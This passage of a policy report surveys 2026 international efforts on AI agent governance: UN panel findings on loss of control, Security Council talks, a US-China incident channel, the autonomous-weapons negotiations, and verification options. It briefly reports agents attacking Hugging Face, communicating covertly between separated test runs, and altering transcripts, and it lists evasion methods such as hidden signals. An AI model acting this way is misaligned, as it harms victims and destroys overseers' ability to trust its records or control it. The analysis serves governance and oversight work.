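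Other researchers would begin with existing international law. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, argues that agents can cause cross-border problems, such as interference in elections, that national regulation cannot handle alone. It looks to international law and global norms that were not written for AI, and an article in Just Security makes the same case. One long-standing rule is that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. That might oblige a government to act once it learned that a domestic company's agents were attacking a foreign hospital. The rule would not have helped in the first days of the attack on Hugging Face, when even OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. States also disagree about how it applies to computer networks.

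### The diplomacy of 2026

In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may miss their chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. UN News lists two main warnings about agents: there is no scientific guarantee that they will follow instructions, and people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

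The panel presented these findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It is open to all 193 UN member states and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose rules.

The panel took the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September, from the attack on Hugging Face. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel concludes that the task for governments is shifting from AI models to AI agents, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity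 as options, but did not recommend a treaty or any other specific measure.

That same week, 20 countries and the European Union called for advanced AI to remain under human control. Supporters include Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (El Khyat, 2026, *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*). They also called for talks about an international institution that could help set common standards. The call creates no enforceable rules, and neither the United States nor China is among the supporters El Khyat names.

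On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, briefed the Council with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them.

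Two days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the arrangement in a one-page statement with few details (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Officials had earlier discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

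The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents hacked a Chinese hospital during a test, China might suspect an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. But officials can pass on only what they know, so the channel also needs domestic rules that make companies detect and report incidents quickly.

These efforts deal with human control much more often than with communication between agents.

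| Text or meeting | Autonomy or human control | Communication between agents |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel's July report | Finds no reliable way to control highly autonomous systems | Not among the main warnings that UN News lists |
| UN panel's September brief | Defines and analyses loss of control | Describes agents that communicated between test runs meant to stay separate |
| Call by 20 countries and the EU | Asks for meaningful human oversight | Absent from El Khyat's account |
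| Security Council briefings | Bengio and Altman called for action on loss of control | Absent from Xinhua's account |
| US–China arrangement | Covers AI incidents; Wu reports no limit on autonomy | Absent from Wu's account |

Technical experts have paid more attention to communication between agents, which gives diplomats material to work from if they take up the subject. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, among them multi-agent stability, traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent. At a panel in February, Bengio named agents that interact with one another as a key emerging risk (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a workshop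 it held with Brookings, concludes that current frameworks cannot deal with the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact.

### What the United States and China want

The US government opposes any central authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had argued that "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning partnerships among free-market economies that leave companies free to invest and researchers to make discoveries. President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026).

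The United States had already made this objection at the UN in September 2025, when it favoured national control and cooperation with like-minded countries (Digital Watch, *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). The best argument for this position is that a body of 193 states would be regulating companies that are mostly in two of them. Countries with no AI industry would lose little from a bad rule, and governments that censor their own citizens would help decide what agents may do. The argument's weakness is that accidents do harm countries with no AI industry, as Australia found.

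At the UN Security Council meeting, China called for shared governance through the UN, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and President Xi repeated the idea in Washington, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

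China risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States blocks it. Letting foreign inspectors examine its companies' models would be better evidence that China accepts oversight. The American position is also more flexible than it sounds. The government rejects a global authority, but two days after Kratsios spoke, it agreed to the incident channel, a narrow deal with its main rival.

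### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have tried before to agree on limits to machine autonomy. Since 2014 they have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, many governments hoped to begin negotiating a treaty. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

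The UN arms conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day and then rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. An expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026).

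The convention's consensus rule explains much of this. It has 128 parties, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and any of them can block a decision. Even if each were 99% likely to accept a text, and all of them decided independently, the chance that none would object is only

0.99^128 ≈ 28%.

States that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most countries joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The 20 countries that called for human control over AI could do the same, but a treaty on agents without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers. Its members could still set conditions for agents sold in their own markets.

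States may find it easier to agree on commercial agents than on weapons. A state that gives up an autonomous weapon may lose a military advantage, whereas hotels and travel companies in different countries benefit when their agents use the same identifiers and formats. Agents used by armies and intelligence services would be the hardest to agree on, and governments would probably exclude them from any agreement, as the EU AI Act already excludes them from its rules.

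The weapons talks show that states can agree more easily on a rule about one decision than on a rule about autonomy in general. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not have to define an autonomous system or say how much autonomy was too much. Similar rules could require a person to approve any attack an agent makes on a foreign network, or any change it makes to the controls of a power station.

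### What could states verify?

Arms control treaties work best for objects that inspectors can count. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Agents are harder to count. A missile takes months to build, but someone can copy an agent in minutes, move it to another country and give it new permissions without leaving anything a satellite could see.

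States could still check some promises about agents.

| A state's promise | What others could check | How the state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Its companies will not train models above a set size | Chip purchases, electricity use and large data centres | Divide the training among undeclared sites |
| Its companies will test models before release | Joint test results, and whether the released model is the one tested | Let companies add risky tools or instructions later |
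| Its agents will keep to listed permissions | Harness settings and logs on the day of an inspection | Change the settings when the inspectors leave |
| It will report serious incidents | Reports and logs from victims in other countries | Hide incidents that affect only its own citizens |
| Its agents will not communicate secretly | Approved channels and samples of messages | Use hidden signals or private servers |

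Training is the easiest to check because it needs so much equipment. Inspections would still find only some violations. If inspectors visited 18 of a country's 200 large data centres at random each year, they would have a 9% chance of visiting any particular one that year. Intelligence about where to look would improve the odds. But a limit on training doesn't restrict how much autonomy people later give the finished model.

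To check that a company released the model it had tested, inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model's files with one of the model in use. The fingerprints would differ if the files had been changed. This check would not cover the harness or the tools connected to the model.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council that states need systems for assessing the most capable models and verifying one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. Such records would show investigators far more than a summary, but they may contain passwords, personal data and trade secrets, and a rival state could learn new methods of attack from them. The records also have to be reliable,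 but agents had altered some of the transcripts that METR studied after the attack on Hugging Face.

Victims' records are the best way to check whether states report incidents, because the state that should report an incident does not control them. If Australia finds a foreign agent in a government database and the developer's country never reports it, Australia has evidence that the country broke its promise to report incidents. Agent identifiers would strengthen this evidence by showing which company to ask.

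### Which agreements look reachable?

**Incident reports** are the most promising area for international agreement. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked the Security Council for some form of shared reporting or notification, and the United States and China have already agreed to a channel. Nuclear safety also provides a good precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not admit for two days, states took just five months to adopt a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

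Companies and governments may hesitate to report an incident that exposes a weakness or leads to a fine. Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from blame. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered can take part. If the same rules applied to the database in Australia, Australia would lead the investigation and the United States could take part.

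States would have to agree on common definitions first, or at least at the same time. Even within the United States, New York and California set different reporting deadlines, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing. If states copied that exclusion into an international definition, they might never have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A better definition would cover any agent that enters another organisation's systems without permission, even during a test. It should also cover harm that several agents cause together without any of them breaking a rule, though such incidents are much harder to recognise.

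Joint tests could begin with a few willing governments and companies. Altman and Amodei, who head two leading developers, have both publicly called for common international testing standards. China's participation is less certain, and so is American support for tests run by a UN agency. As a small first step, two countries' institutes could run the same test on the same pair of agents and compare the results. They would have to keep some scenarios secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

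**Red lines** are easy to announce, but compliance with them is hard to verify. Amodei proposed starting with narrow prohibitions that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced those weapons under a 1972 convention, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. A ban on agents that copy themselves to other people's computers would also be hard to verify, although victims in other countries might find the copies.

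A red line can be useful even if no one verifies compliance. It gives companies a common rule to build into their products, and it makes a violation harder to excuse when someone discovers one. States are more likely to respect a red line when they have little to gain by crossing it. No government gains from a commercial booking agent that spreads to foreign computers, but an intelligence service might want an agent that spreads this way.
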